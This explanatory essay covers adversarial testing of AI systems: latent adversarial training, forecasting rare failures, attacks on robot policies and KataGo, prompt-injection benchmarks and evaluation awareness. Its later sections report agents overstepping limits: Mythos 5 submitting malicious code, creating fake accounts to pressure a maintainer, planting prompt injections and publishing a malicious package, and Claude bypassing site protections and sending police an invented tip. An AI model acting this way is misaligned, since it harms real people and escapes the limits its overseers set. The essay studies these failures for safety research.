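Suppose half of all attempts succeed on each of two models. On the first, the judge marks 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it marks 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so publishing its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors caused the difference.

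### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training avoids the choice between kinds of text by searching the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Activations vary continuously, so the norm ball and gradient search work again. If e stands for the model's early layers and h for the rest, the training problem is:

minimise over θ the average, over training texts, of the maximum over δ in the ball of L(h(e(x) + δ), y)

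Ordinary adversarial training would add δ to the input x instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent adversarial training, which searches for the δ that best brings out a particular harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave safely despite it.

This approach can cover many attacks at once. Many differently worded prompts may put the model into similar internal states, so a single δ can stand in for attacks that nobody has thought of. If the model behaves well throughout the ball, any new attack that produces a state inside it fails.

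The objection is that no prompt can produce most of the activations in the ball. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, but these produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space. A failure found at some δ may therefore not correspond to any prompt. The validity rule is also hard to apply, because nobody can read an activation to check what request it represents. A large δ could turn the activation for a harmless chemistry question into the activation for a dangerous one, and the model should then change its answer.

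These problems matter more for testing than for training. A developer can train on impossible states and then use real prompts to check whether the model has improved, but a failure rate measured on impossible states doesn't predict how often the model will fail for users.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, found that the method could make image and text models more robust to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted through the training data. They also report cases in which robustness training made models less robust to new failures. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's success rate against the model with latent adversarial training was 65.4 percentage points higher than that of automated attacks, the largest gap among the three defences that the team attacked in both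 ways. The model's training evidently didn't cover the states that people reached through conversation. The experiment had no undefended model for comparison, so the method may still have helped somewhat.

### Forecasting from a small sample

These searches all look for failures without estimating how often they will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures among a very large number of queries from a sample that contains none. They use the fact that a chat model's answers to the same query vary. A query that produces a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p.

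Small probabilities add up at scale. With one answer per query, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

If p is one in a million for every query, a million queries give a 63% chance of a failure. Usually, though, a few unusual queries carry much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst ones will be:

1. Estimate p for every query in the sample, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
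2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has p = 10^−6 and the worst in a thousand has p = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have p = 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A sample of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failure.

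Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

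The average error in the wider test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny, but an error of a factor of 1,000 still matters to a developer who expects billions of queries.

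The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. This was true in the experiments because one language model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same prompt, and the team then divided them into "test" and "deployment" sets. The results support extrapolating to larger numbers of queries, but not to different users. Suppose one real query in 10,000 comes from a skilled attacker and has a 10% chance of success. A sample of 1,000 real queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the ten highest scores would then not reflect them. A million queries would contain about 100, and about ten would succeed.

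Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They think optimised search has the opposite weaknesses, because it can find failures too rare to ever occur and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong space.

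## Search spaces for agents

An AI agent makes a move or uses a tool, observes how the world has changed, and acts again, so its own choices affect what it meets next. A test case for an agent is therefore a whole environment that unfolds over time, as in the driving simulations.

Early attacks on such systems carried over the methods used on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes attacks that altered the inputs of programs trained to play four Atari games. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, object that real attackers rarely have this power. A pedestrian can change what a driverless car sees by stepping into the road, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker has to act inside the environment:

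next state = T(current state, adversary's action, agent's action)

T stands for the rules of the game or the laws of physics. The tester searches for an adversary policy, a rule that picks the adversary's action in every state.

| Search space | What the tester varies | Why a test case is plausible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent's legal moves | The opponent's policy | The rules or the physics allow it | Failures that need no opponent |
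| Content the agent reads | A web page, email or file | Outsiders can write such content | Failures on harmless content |
| Whole simulated situations | The task, tools, people and obstacles | The tester judges that it could happen | Whatever the simulation gets wrong |

### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned contact games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker and cross a line. The team froze the runner's policy, which made its reactions a fixed part of the environment, and trained a new blocker by ordinary reinforcement learning. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training.

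The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

To find out why the fallen blocker beat the runner, the team replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the fallen blocker. Against the normal blocker, however, blinding the runner raised the blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. The fallen blocker therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

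To check whether any strange opponent might have had this effect, the team also tested a limp blocker and one that moved at random. Both won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout, however, limp and random goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, so some of the trained adversary's success there may not have required search.

The results also varied between victims. In sumo, a player that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did.

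Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could then no longer handle a normal blocker unless it had trained against both. When the team repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. This is some progress for the defence, because tripping over an obstacle is a more ordinary weakness than collapsing at the sight of one.

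### Legal moves in Go

A simulated robot that has trained against only a few opponents may be an easy target. KataGo, by contrast, was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that could only place stones or pass, like any player. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

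The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

The team then attacked the version with that rule and found a different weakness. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

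The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Wang and colleagues treat this as proof that they found a specific weakness and did not just train a better program. One of them, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the strategy against several other programs.

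The adversary reached each position by playing within the rules of Go, so nobody could dismiss the games as unrealistic inputs. But the rules don't determine how often a position comes up. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The failure was very rare until someone published it, after which an opponent could produce it in most games.

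### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new network, it won again with a slightly different version of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this defence for another year and tried two more in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table covers both studies.

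| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | A new trick, giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
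| May 2024, both tricks added to training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the nine-round defence, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had not been part of the earlier rounds. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it also found a ring attack. Their third defence changed the program's type of neural network, but that version lost to ring attacks too.

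Wang and colleagues had hoped that enough training of this kind might make attacks take too much computation. Retraining their adversary had taken more computation for each point of win rate than the original attack. The later results are discouraging, because the May 2024 network lost more than half its games even when it examined 16 times as many positions as the May 2023 one. The attackers had also improved, so the training may still have helped, but the network hadn't learned a general defence against rings. To a person, the various rings differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against.

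### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An assistant that handles someone's email reads text written by strangers. An attacker can send it a message containing an instruction, such as a request to forward private files, and hope that the assistant obeys. This is called prompt injection. The attacker controls only that message and can't change the user's request or the assistant's tools.

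AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents that use simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in which a tool returns data containing a hostile instruction. It also measures whether the agent still finishes the user's task, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

The validity rule is hard to apply because a user may want the assistant to follow some of the instructions it finds. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email that says "please send me the agenda", the user may want it to send the agenda. The tester therefore has to plant instructions that no reasonable user would want carried out.

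*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3%, made an agent break its rules. Attackers can try repeatedly, though, and most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

Defences look much stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. After KataGo's first defence, the original ring attack won 0% of games, but a retrained version won 92%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.6, which stopped every stored human attack and most of GPT-Red's.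 A stored collection is useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence that a defence will stop a new attacker.

### When the agent suspects a test

Tests in simulated situations can look for failures that nobody provoked. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. Such a result is harder to interpret than one from a robot simulator, because a language model may notice that a scene is staged and act differently.

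Evaluation awareness is the agent's version of the reality gap, because a model may recognise a scenario as a test even when everything in it could happen at a real company. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that this awareness has already influenced test results. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic declined to report full results for a set of extreme scenarios because the model had so often remarked that they were tests.

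Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the runs. Then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those, a measured misbehavior rate of 1% across all runs means that it misbehaves in 10% of the others. Even the 10% may be a poor forecast of its behavior in deployment, because the runs that raise no suspicion could differ in other ways, such as by offering less temptation. The 90% figure is also uncertain, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

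### Tests made from real traffic

One remedy is to start from conversations that really happened. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Take past conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove details that identify the account.
2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply in place of the old one. If the model uses tools, a second model imitates the tools' responses, with access to the record of what happened originally.
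3. Grade the replies for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools. OpenAI tracked 20 categories.
4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the rate after release.

The forecasts did better than simpler methods. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of eleven cases. It was also closer than a set of challenging prompts in all four cases compared. With so few cases, results at least this favourable would occur by chance about 11% and 6% of the time, respectively, if the methods were equally good and the cases independent. A forecast can also be closer than a poor baseline and still be inaccurate.

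The paper's evidence on whether models can tell they are being tested may matter more. Models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulated deployment as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional safety benchmarks as tests nearly 100% of the time.

Real traffic also misses some failures. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing. The earlier turns also come from an older model, so the test may miss situations that the new model would have created by acting differently from the start of a long task. Most outside testers can't get private traffic. OpenAI has tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but notes that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and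 that the ways people use AI have changed since the chats were collected.

In Anthropic's automated audits, a language model plays the user and the tools, and changes the scenario until the tested model does something worrying. Anthropic publishes frequencies from these audits but calls them a rough ballpark. The audits are designed to find interesting failures, and their details are often tailored to the models under study, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The rates are not meant to match failure rates in deployment, so they are unsuitable as forecasts.

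Anthropic tries to make the audits look real. In March 2026, it introduced the realism win rate, which measures how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real ones, and studied the effect of giving the auditor resources from real deployments. Even a perfect score would not show how often the tested situation comes up in practice.

### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a security puzzle and access to the open internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and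 created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted prompt injections, which are instructions meant to trick other AI systems, in this case coding assistants.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if the evaluators had invented them. Perhaps it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation without internet access. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added facts to it and let the model continue.

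The team added as many as 16 facts, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 facts in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When asked directly after about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Only an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

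A tester who relied on questions would therefore have concluded that the model knew better than to attack, and varying only the facts about the target would have revealed nothing that mattered. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the models of motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the models' written reasoning and answers.

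The team then built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
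| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are uncertain for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where one is easy. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for holding back, but the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

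The 60% figure is also not a forecast of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. In the original evaluation, it took unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of runs. Every simulated challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which probably brought the model closer to the decision.

### Taking the real world for a simulation

A model that believes its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would if it thought they were real, which can make a test too pessimistic. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. One could argue that such runs shouldn't count because attacking an imaginary developer harms nobody.

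Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting them as important evidence anyway, and the summer's other incidents support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package online would not be acceptable. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour.

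The models in these four cases had been misinformed, so their error was more excusable than the one in AISI's test. But a deployed agent will sometimes be wrong about whether its surroundings are real, so a test should include settings where the agent makes that mistake.

Anthropic found these cases by searching its logs, much as others search photo archives. It first searched about 141,000 runs and found three cases. The fourth was in a set of runs with internet access that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

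### Ordinary websites

No attacker was involved in the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes. Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in ways that nobody had intended. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. A search over an opponent's moves or over planted instructions would have contained none of them, because the sites were just being themselves. They belong to the space of whole situations:

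| What Claude did | A simulated situation that could contain it |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A flawed site, and a task that is easier to finish by exploiting it |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Ordinary sites with forms that have consequences |
| Got around a token or fee that protected some data | A locked source with a way round the lock |
| Used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool | A task that needs a page the tool won't fetch |

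The safety requirement a test checks matters as much as the situations it searches. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved killing. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model was assigned tasks on randomly chosen sites, including a police page that asked for information. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes a news report that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. A false tip isn't obviously "destructive", so an automatic check for those five things might have passed it. A requirement never to submit a form that a real person will act on would have caught it.

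Choosing websites at random is in some ways an ideal search, since every page is real. It found the failure, though Anthropic noticed only ten weeks later. But unlike misclassifying a photograph, a mistake on a real website can harm the people involved. A false tip, for example, can waste a detective's time. Testers can send the agent to copies of the sites instead, but this gives it one more clue that it is being tested.
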